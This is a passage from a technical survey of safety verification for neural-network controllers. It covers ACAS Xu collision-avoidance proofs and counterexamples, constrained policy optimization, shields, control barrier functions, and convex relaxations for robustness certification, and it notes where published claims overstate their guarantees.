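| φ4 | The same, if the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | True for all |
| φ5, φ6, φ9, φ10 | One particular advisory in one particular region | 1 each | True |
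| φ7 | With large vertical separation, the network never outputs a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| φ8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", it outputs "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

This was an advance, since earlier tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. It also found a real fault. The input that violated φ8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had shown up in simulations. The failures of φ2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep turning for a while even if the intruder is far away.

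### From "safety properties" to "safety"

All ten properties concern a single run of a network, which takes one set of measurements and returns one advisory. Katz and colleagues did not claim that these properties guarantee collision avoidance. They suggested combining Reluplex with an earlier analysis of the lookup-table controller to verify that following the networks' advice "indeed leads to collision avoidance". Their statement that the networks saved memory "without compromising safety" came from an earlier study of the compression, not from their own proofs.

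Others used looser language. In the 2017 blog post *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, a researcher at Intel Labs, which was sponsoring the project, asked how we can know that neural networks "won't steer us the wrong way", then introduced the tool as one that can verify "safety properties" of a network that gives collision-avoidance advice. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that its method could "prove safety for 177 regions" of inputs. Safety here meant that the network would not output any wrong advisory in the region or, for 52 of the regions, only that it would not output certain wrong ones. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment as an attempt "to verify the safety of ACAS Xu networks", although the experiment tested only a few of the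 single-run properties from 2017.

These are mild overreadings. Specialists would have known what the words meant, and nobody is known to have flown an aircraft relying on them. The harm was probably to research. The networks and their properties became a standard benchmark for verifiers, and Bak and Tran complained in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe* (2022) that most of the resulting work had neglected collision avoidance, "the main point of the system".

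Some researchers had already said what was missing. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) wrote in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that verification "must include the system dynamics", meaning how the aircraft move. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, wrote of the 45 networks that "we lack a proof that no collision can happen".

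### Why the properties do not add up to avoiding a collision

Proving that a network satisfies φ3 guarantees little about safety. The property applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft that carries ACAS Xu (the drone). The drone must be flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Bak and Tran count anything within 500 feet at the same height as a near mid-air collision, so if the two aircraft are level when φ3 applies, no advisory can prevent one.

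A controller that output "clear of conflict" until the intruder was 1,800 feet away, then ordered a turn, would satisfy φ3 but let the aircraft fly into fast head-on traffic. The property covers only about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range by volume. It is still worth checking, because a network that failed it would be plainly broken.

An encounter also involves many decisions. It can easily last a minute, with a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the distance and angles that the network receives next. Sixty advisories can each look reasonable and still lead to a collision. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, lists this "cumulative effect of multiple decisions" among the main obstacles to verification. Each advisory also determines which network produces the next one. Even when the two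 aircraft stay at the same height, control can switch among five networks, whereas φ5 to φ10 each concern a single network.

Single-run properties can guarantee safety if chosen for that purpose. Julian and Kochenderfer describe earlier work that started from how the aircraft move and derived what a network would have to output in each situation to keep the closed loop safe. (A closed loop is a controller and the physical system it steers, each acting on the other over time.) In assume-guarantee terms, those required outputs are exactly what the proof about the aircraft assumes of the network. The 2017 properties were instead based on what sensible advice ought to look like, such as no needless turns. Nobody had shown that a drone whose advice met those properties would avoid collisions.

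### Working backwards from a collision

People had analysed closed loops before 2022, but under tight restrictions. Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for two simplified stand-ins they had built for the real systems. In the horizontal one, the drone always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues made closed-loop test problems from the 45 real networks, but according to Sheikhi and Bak, these allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty about position, around specific test cases.

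Bak and Tran set out to cover every speed and direction for which the designers had trained the networks. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once, and that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), which is the range at which the networks become active. The method then goes as follows:

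1. Add a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The first grid used 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network now has a finite number of possible inputs, so one can find out what it does by running it on each of them, without analysing its insides.
2. Divide all possible collisions into pieces. With the intruder at a fixed point and flying east, there are 4 squares for the drone's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the drone's heading, 5 possible last advisories, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft were level throughout or closing vertically. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 pieces.
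3. Take one piece and run the motion backwards for one second. The piece includes the advisory that the drone has just followed, so the equations give the exact set of states it could have come from.
4. Run each network that could have been in charge on the rounded states in that set. Keep only the states in which the network would really have issued that advisory.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no states are left, nothing can lead to this collision. If a state turns up with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, there is a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.
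6. Fly that path forwards with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original system is unsafe. If they don't, make the grid finer and start again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system. A safety proof therefore covers only the rounded version, which leaves a model gap. Flying the drone with the rounding step installed would close the gap, and Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier. They note that the resulting system would behave like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.

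### What the analysis found

The method usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approached a drone flying at 140. The controller ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. The collision might reflect the system's limited range more than bad advice.

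Another case is much harder to excuse. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the drone, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of its path. From the starting positions that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight on. Instead, with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, the controller commands a weak right turn. It keeps the drone turning right, almost 90 degrees in total, until the two aircraft are 250 feet apart.

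A third collision, with a much slower intruder, probably comes from how the networks receive angles. The direction to the intruder is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an intruder directly behind the drone moves slightly, the angle can jump from one end of the scale to the other. When that happened, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the aircraft came too close 16 seconds later. A property that holds on both sides of the jump would not reveal this problem.

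Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tested only fast drones. With drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000, they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

This proof covers a narrow range of conditions. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, and few unmanned aircraft come near it. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second, but two such aircraft meeting head-on can enter and leave the 500-foot circle in half a second. They say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

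The favourable assumptions limit what this proof shows about real flights, where sensors are noisy and intruders turn. But they make the counterexamples more convincing, because neither a bad sensor nor a slow response could have caused those collisions.

### How much simulation would have shown

The developers of the compressed system had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters drawn from realistic flight patterns. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of the same size under their own assumptions, choosing the starting conditions at random. With both aircraft at the same height, the batches averaged about 17 collisions each. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so a team that ran one batch would probably have seen none.

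The simulations also missed the more surprising collisions. Among the 150 million level encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 390. With different starting heights, the fastest drone to collide in simulation was flying at 343 feet per second, but the search found a collision at 964.

These figures are not accident rates, since real aircraft do not fly at random speeds and headings. The original simulations were run to compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A controller can do well on that measure, preventing many more collisions than it causes, and still be unsafe in Bak and Tran's sense, which means that at least one collision is possible.

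Sheikhi and Bak later let the intruder hold a constant turn. When they varied all the starting conditions at once, collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as common as with an intruder that flew straight. When they fixed some of the conditions, the effect was much less regular, and some turns made collisions rarer. No controller could prevent every collision with a turning intruder, because a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the drone will catch it. A useful guarantee would have to assume limits on what the intruder can do.

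The refutation also applies only to the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had described in 2017 as an early prototype. It does not show whether the lookup table or later versions of ACAS Xu are safe. Bak and Tran's original title did not mention the prototype, but the version in the proceedings of NASA's 2022 formal methods symposium is called *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. Readers can overgeneralize from a counterexample as easily as from a proof, and adding "Early Prototype" makes this less likely.

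### Closed-loop verification since then

In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak thought that verifying the original networks over their full range, without rounding, was "currently out of reach" of the available tools. Rounding does not solve the problem in general, because each extra measurement multiplies the number of cases. Even for ACAS Xu, halving all the grid sizes would produce about 32 times as many pieces.

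Most other tools work forwards, computing every state the system might reach from its starting states. They usually have to overestimate this set, so a collision they report may not be real. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, explain that backward methods have scaled poorly because working out which inputs to a network could have produced a given output is hard. Bak and Tran had avoided this problem by rounding. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) presents three ways to work backwards without rounding, by computing a cautious set of earlier states, and combines them with forward analysis. This saves work because the forward analysis can stop once every state it has reached is one from which the backward analysis has shown that the system reaches its goal. The combined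 method performs better than earlier ones, but the computation it needs still rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the system.

Other researchers are adapting tools built for single runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using a leading network verifier for control problems. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) drops one of Bak and Tran's favourable assumptions, that the controller has exact position data.

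*Closing the Loop* (2026) splits a closed-loop problem into smaller cases and bounds what can happen in each. It first defines the system it verifies using eleven items, only one of which is the network. The others include the possible starting states, the equations of motion, the disturbances, the length of a time step, the number of steps, the goal and the states that count as unsafe at each step. The 2017 properties specified the network and a range of inputs, but almost none of the rest.

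## Safe reinforcement learning and its assumptions, 2017 to 2026

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which stayed fixed while people analysed them, a reinforcement learning controller changes as it learns. A program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. Mistakes in a simulator hurt no one, but a robot arm that learns this way in a factory might hit someone before it has learned not to. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold during learning as well as afterwards.

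They usually describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A *constrained* decision process adds a cost for unwanted events and a limit d. The agent must then find the policy π that earns the most reward while satisfying

J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and E is the average over many runs. Because the limit d applies to an average, it allows some bad runs. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that crashes about once in a hundred runs satisfies the constraint.

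### A bound on average cost

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented a method, known as CPO, for training neural networks under such constraints. The agent learns through a series of small updates to its policy. To find out exactly what a new policy costs, one would have to run it, and by then it may have done harm. CPO instead estimates the cost from data gathered with the old policy. This works only if the two policies are similar, so CPO limits each update to a "trust region", in which the average difference between the policies' action probabilities (measured by a quantity called KL divergence) is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that if an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

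J(π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Suppose the agent takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. The quantity ε is the largest change this causes in expected future cost, over all states.

With the ordinary settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the numerator is about 0.14ε and the denominator is 0.0001, so the policy may exceed its limit by about 1,400ε. In the paper's experiments, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, even an agent that is always in an unsafe state accumulates a total discounted cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Once ε reaches about 0.07, the theorem therefore allows any behaviour.

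Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the limit, but its steps were too small to be practical. CPO as defined above was already a compromise, and the program that people run makes further approximations:

1. It treats the reward and the cost as straight lines near the current policy, and the difference between policies as a quadratic.
2. It estimates every quantity from a sample of runs.
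3. It solves the resulting equations approximately, because the matrix involved is too large to invert.
4. It shrinks the proposed step until the estimated constraints appear to hold.
5. If no allowed step seems to satisfy the constraint, it ignores reward for that update and only tries to reduce cost. The theorem does not cover this case.

Achiam and colleagues described all of this and warned that the errors could produce a policy that breaks its constraint. To compensate, they added an extra penalty in most of their experiments when a learned model predicted that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. But elsewhere in the paper they wrote that their method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is more than they had proved even for the exact update. In their tests on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples, CPO stayed close to its constraint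 limits.

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on harder problems in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used 18 environments from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for agents that should respect constraints while they learn. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards, and the layout changes at the start of every run. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with a simpler method, which subtracts a penalty for each unsafe step and raises the penalty while the average is above the limit. It guarantees nothing about the policies it produces during training.

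| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method with no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO, a similar method, with an adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 |

These figures are averages at the end of training, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. CPO failed to fully meet its limit on "virtually all" of the environments. On the four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than the unconstrained method did. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and said the result contradicted the 2017 paper, whose first author also co-wrote theirs.

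The comparison has some weaknesses. Ray and colleagues left out the model that predicted unsafe states, counted costs without discounting later ones, and tuned each method by hand. The penalty methods also stayed within the limit partly because they achieved little, earning almost no reward on the four-legged robot. Still, the method backed by a theorem broke its limits much more than the methods without one.

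The original claim persisted after these results. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) credits CPO with "theoretical guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction throughout all training". Citing the 2017 paper, it also says that CPO generally enforces constraints better than primal-dual methods, which include adjustable penalties. It mentions the straight-line approximation but applies the guarantee to the whole algorithm. This is a mild overreading of a model gap, since the theorem concerns an exact update and the program computes an approximate one. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) had already listed CPO among the methods that usually become safer with training but offer no formal safety guarantee.

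### Shields

Another approach is to block an agent's unsafe actions without restricting how the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the program that blocks them a shield. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-litre hot water tank must never overflow or run dry. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

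They build the shield before learning starts, as follows:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".
2. Write a rough model of the environment. Here, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litres per second.
3. Combine the two into a game. The controller chooses actions, and the environment responds in any way the model allows.
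4. Find the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
5. At each step, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in while none flows out. Starting from 93 litres, the level could reach at most 99, but from 94 the tank could fill up.

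The proof makes almost no assumptions about the agent, so the rule holds however badly the agent behaves, which is a big advantage over CPO. But the guarantee covers the agent and the shield together, so it is lost if someone removes the shield to make the system faster. Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on after training, because an agent may never learn to avoid bad actions if the shield always replaces them.

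The proof assumes that the model allows for everything the environment can do. In the game used to build the shield, the controller wins immediately if the environment does something the model rules out. This is reasonable, since no shield could cover every conceivable world, but it leaves the shield with no strategy for cases where the model is wrong.

Suppose a car's shield is proved safe on the assumption that the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s². A car braking at a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so from 20 m/s (72 km/h) it needs 400/12, or about 33 metres. The shield therefore lets the car drive at 20 m/s with an obstacle 35 metres ahead. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (40 km/h), although the proof is correct for the braking it assumes.

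### Control barrier functions

The tank has few enough states for a computer to list them all. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and for systems of that kind engineers often use control barrier functions. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the theory for systems whose motion follows the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the control, such as how hard to brake. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available control satisfies

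ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly when it is large but not to fall at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. Under some smoothness conditions, if the controller always satisfies the inequality, a system that starts in the safe set will stay there forever. In practice, a filter changes the learned policy's proposed control just enough to satisfy the inequality.

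For the car, a natural choice is the distance it has to spare:

h = D − v²/(2a)

D is the distance to the obstacle and a is the assumed braking of 6 m/s². If the car actually brakes at b, then

ḣ = −v(1 − b/a)

If α(h) = h, the filter requires braking of at least 3 m/s² at 20 m/s with 10 metres to spare, and the full 6 m/s² with nothing to spare. That command is correct for the filter's model, but the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on the wet road, so at that point h falls at 20 × (1 − 4/6), or 6.7 metres per second, even with the brakes fully on.

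The inequality also depends on the true state. If a sensor reports the obstacle as 5 metres farther away than it is, h looks 5 metres larger and the filter brakes too late, even on a dry road. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors may push a system out of its safe set, but add that a controller that satisfies the inequality will then steer it back. Returning to the safe set is useful for a drone that has drifted over a boundary line, but it doesn't help a car that has already hit something.

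Engineers have taken control barrier functions beyond simulation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about putting them on an F-16 jet.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to disaster. In many settings this rules out nearly every action, so engineers often use *δ-shields*, which block an action only if it makes disaster much more likely than the safest choice would. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that δ-shields "do not guarantee any safety" in the sense one would expect, which is keeping the total probability of disaster below a chosen limit. This composition gap arises because the shield checks each action separately while the risks accumulate. Similarly, a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps adds up to a 63% risk overall.

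Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that certainly ends in disaster, and the total probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the disastrous action only in the first room meets the limit, but one that would take it in both rooms does not. When an agent is about to take that action in the first room, the shield has no way to determine what the agent would have done in the second. A shield that blocks the action therefore interferes with some acceptable agents, while one that allows it in both rooms lets through an agent that is certain to fail.

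Heck and colleagues therefore gave up on perfect permissiveness and built shields that keep the total risk within the limit. These shields take account of what the agent has done so far. They can allow more actions as they process more recorded histories, but building a permissive shield can take many histories. As with classical shields, the guarantee holds within the assumed model.

### What "provably safe" covers

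Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and use. Their searches found 620 papers, of which 47 qualified. They sort these methods by how they prevent unsafe actions. Some replace an unsafe action with a safe one, some move it to the nearest safe action (as a barrier-function filter does), and some let the agent choose only from safe actions.

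The experiments then compared all three approaches on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Agents using the provably safe methods never broke a safety rule, while unprotected agents still did after their training had settled. The protected agents also learned about as fast or faster, which suggests that safety need not slow learning.

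These are good results, but the researchers drew the random disturbances in their simulations from a bounded set, and the safety check had allowed for every disturbance in that set. The tests therefore confirm that the programs behave as the theorem guarantees under its assumptions, but they can't show whether real gusts of wind stay within the bounds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set of tools for building shields that automatically generates the shield's model from the simulated environment in which the agent will run. This makes shields much easier to try out and removes the model gap in those simulations, but someone who wants to shield a physical robot still has to obtain a correct model.

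According to Krasowski and colleagues, a provably safe method needs a model that covers every safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. Building such a model is hard for a car, and some proposals for general AI would need to model much more of the world. The method also needs observations that are accurate within known limits, so for an autonomous system, somebody has to verify the perception module too. Until then, the controller's proof depends on an unverified assumption that the observations are that accurate.

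"Safe" can also mean less than people expect. Researchers often weaken it to *legal safety*, which leaves out unavoidable accidents that others cause. Some weakening is necessary, as the turning intruders in the ACAS Xu work showed. But a passenger who hears that a car is provably safe may not realise that the proof leaves out drivers who run red lights.

Krasowski and colleagues' survey of provably safe methods includes some for disturbances with no upper bound, for which hard guarantees are generally impossible. They acknowledge this and explain that these methods would be provably safe if the disturbance were bounded. A reader who sees only the list will miss that condition.

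### Margins, monitors and imperfect sensors

The simplest remedy for a wrong model is to assume worse conditions. A shield that assumes braking of 4 m/s² would limit the car to 16.7 m/s when an obstacle is 35 metres away, and on the wet road the car would stop in time. But on ice, where braking might be only 1 m/s², a car at 16.7 m/s needs about 140 metres to stop. A shield that always assumed ice would limit the car to about 8 m/s at 35 metres from an obstacle, even on a dry road. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious safety check can leave a vehicle standing at the roadside forever.

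*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this approach formally, defining shields for a set of possible models and requiring that the shield always leave a permitted choice, whichever of the allowed transitions occurs. The guarantee is much less fragile than one for a single model, but someone still has to decide which models belong in the set.

A system can also learn the model as it goes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields that update their estimate of the environment from the agent's experience. Across 21 configurations with 100 runs each, agents without a shield were generally less safe, even though they were heavily penalized for accidents. The first update came after 1,000 episodes and changed the shield the most. Until then, the shield depended largely on its initial assumptions, so it was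 least reliable when the agent had also learned the least. The most optimistic version allowed almost every action during this period.

Other researchers check the assumptions while the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that uses two monitors for adaptive cruise control. One allows only actions proven safe under the model, and the other compares the model with what the car has done. In a later version, the system starts with several models, and the guarantee holds as long as at least one of them is correct at all times. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that makes the assumptions about the environment explicit and detects when one of them fails. The method then revises the specification and builds a new shield from it during operation.

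A monitor like this can prevent many accidents, but it needs evidence before it can react. In the braking example, the car detects the wet road by braking and slowing less than expected. By then it is 35 metres from the obstacle and going too fast to stop, so it would crash even though the monitor's alarm was correct. To prevent this, the car would have to test its brakes earlier, or assume the road was wet and drive more slowly until it had evidence that the road was dry.

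Safety is even harder to guarantee when perception is uncertain. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) considers systems such as an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. The network sometimes misjudges the aircraft's position. Scarbro and Mangal use labelled examples to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs, and give each rate as a range because the data are limited. As the aircraft moves, their shield tracks every set of beliefs about its position that is consistent with these ranges and the observations so far. It allows an action only if that action is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of them.

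The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the system's motion follows the model exactly and the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If the ranges were estimated from pictures taken in clear weather and fog pushes the error rates outside them, the guarantee no longer applies.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability. According to Scarbro and Mangal, this guarantee depends on the data the system encounters in use being statistically like its calibration data. Changing the controller can break this condition because it changes which states the system visits. Adding a shield could also break it, since a shield changes the controller's actions. Their method avoids this problem by estimating error rates separately for each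 state.

In four simulated case studies, the new shield and its variants made the systems safer than existing methods did. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version that checks a sample of the possible beliefs could handle larger problems, but Scarbro and Mangal do not give it the same guarantee.

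## Convex relaxations and the arithmetic behind them, 2018 to 2026

Scarbro and Mangal's shield estimates how often the network that reads the camera images is wrong. Other researchers try to prove properties of the network itself. For an image classifier, the property is usually *robustness*, which means that every image within a small distance ε of a given image gets the same class.

Reluplex could answer many such questions exactly for the small ACAS Xu networks. But exact verification is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially longer as the number of neurons grows. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that Reluplex can need several hours to find the smallest change that alters the output of a network of that size. Practical networks can have millions of neurons. Many researchers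 have therefore settled for *relaxed* verifiers, which are fast and sound but incomplete, meaning they fail to prove some true claims.

### A triangle in place of a neuron

A ReLU, max(0, z), has a bend at zero. Exact verifiers such as Reluplex may have to treat the two sides as separate cases, but a relaxed verifier avoids this. It first works out a lowest value l and a highest value u for the neuron's input z. If l is negative and u is positive, it then lets the neuron's output h be any number that satisfies

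h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these three lines enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the true ReLU. The triangle is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Computers can quickly find the largest and smallest values of an output over such sets. Since the triangle includes every pair of z and h the neuron can produce, any bound that holds for the triangle also holds for the neuron.

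Consider a tiny network whose input x ranges from −1 to 1. It has two identical neurons, h₁ = h₂ = max(0, x), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. The crudest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so as far as this method can tell, y could be as high as 1. With triangles, each neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least max(0, x), so

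y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5, so triangles can prove that y ≤ 0.6 but intervals cannot. Neither method can prove that y ≤ 0.25, although that is also true.

The triangles give a loose bound because each one constrains only one neuron. At x = 0 they allow h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, although two identical neurons can't give different outputs. Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the error. Both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, so y is exactly 0 in each case. *Branch and bound* verifiers make such splits only where the bounds are too loose. Given enough time, they can prove every true claim of this kind, but they may need exponentially many splits.

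The proof that y ≤ 0.6 assumes these weights, inputs from −1 to 1, and exact real arithmetic. If further training raised the first neuron's weight from 1 to 1.7, y would be 0.7 at x = 1. If x could range from −2 to 2, the triangle relaxation would prove only that y ≤ 1. A real computer rounds, which leaves a model gap between the network in the proof and the one that runs.

A verifier for a classifier bounds the *margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. If it proves that the margin stays above zero for every image within distance ε of the original, the predicted class can't change within that distance. If the lower bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose.

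### Certified accuracy

Each proof of this kind covers one image, so researchers describe a whole network by its *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a chosen distance. In important early work from 2018, Wong and Kolter computed bounds from the dual of the relaxed problem, according to Salman and colleagues. The dual is a companion problem in which every trial solution gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter also trained networks with these bounds, which made the networks much faster to verify.

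Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, report results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 57.7% of the test images correctly. Their certifier proved the network's answers robust for 46.12% of the images at a distance of 0.141, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range. The certified accuracy, which counts only images that are both certified robust and correctly classified, was 35.95%. About a tenth of the images were therefore certified but misclassified, which is possible because robustness requires only that the answer be stable.

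An image without a certificate may still be robust. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked the same network and found that at least 33.4% of the test images are not robust. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Certified accuracy is also measured on a particular set of test images. Those certificates do not cover new photographs, so a user who wants a guarantee for one has to run the certifier on it. If new photographs differ from the test images, the share that can be certified may be much smaller.

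In 2019 Salman and colleagues showed that many existing relaxed verifiers, which had looked quite different, all relax one layer at a time and can do no better than the best relaxation of that type. For a ReLU, the best one is the triangle. In the tiny network above, no method of this type can get the bound below 0.5.

To find out how much this matters, they used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the best relaxation exactly for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They looked for the smallest change to an image that changes how the network classifies it. A verifier gives a lower bound on the size of this change, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The best relaxation's lower bound was only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's, and the upper bound from attacks was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large. A network that is provably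 safe up to 0.02 might therefore fail at 0.03 or not until 0.1.

The convex relaxation barrier, described in 2019, applies only to methods that relax each layer separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presented a tighter relaxation of a single neuron that overcomes this limit. The fast version of its method proved more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. Branch and bound also overcomes the limit, but it takes more computing time.

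The best current verifiers combine relaxed bounds with case splitting. Their developers have compared them every year since 2020 in an international competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that seven tools completed the 2025 round, which had 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes relaxed bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where needed. According to Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the best verifiers can now check robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but networks with more than a few million are still difficult.

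The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample to see whether it violates the property. A false "proved" could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. This check runs on an ordinary computer, which rounds numbers, while most of the proofs concern exact arithmetic. According to Murray, five of the seven tools, including the winner and the runner-up, assume real-number arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

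### The best estimate can be wrong

Robotics engineers use relaxations for a different purpose. A robot may have to work out where an object is, or how the robot itself has moved, from points that a neural network has picked out in camera images. Some of these measurements are *outliers*, meaning that they are badly wrong, for example because the network has misplaced a car's wheel. So the robot looks for the estimate that best fits the measurements while ignoring some of them. This problem is not convex, so an ordinary search may settle on an estimate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

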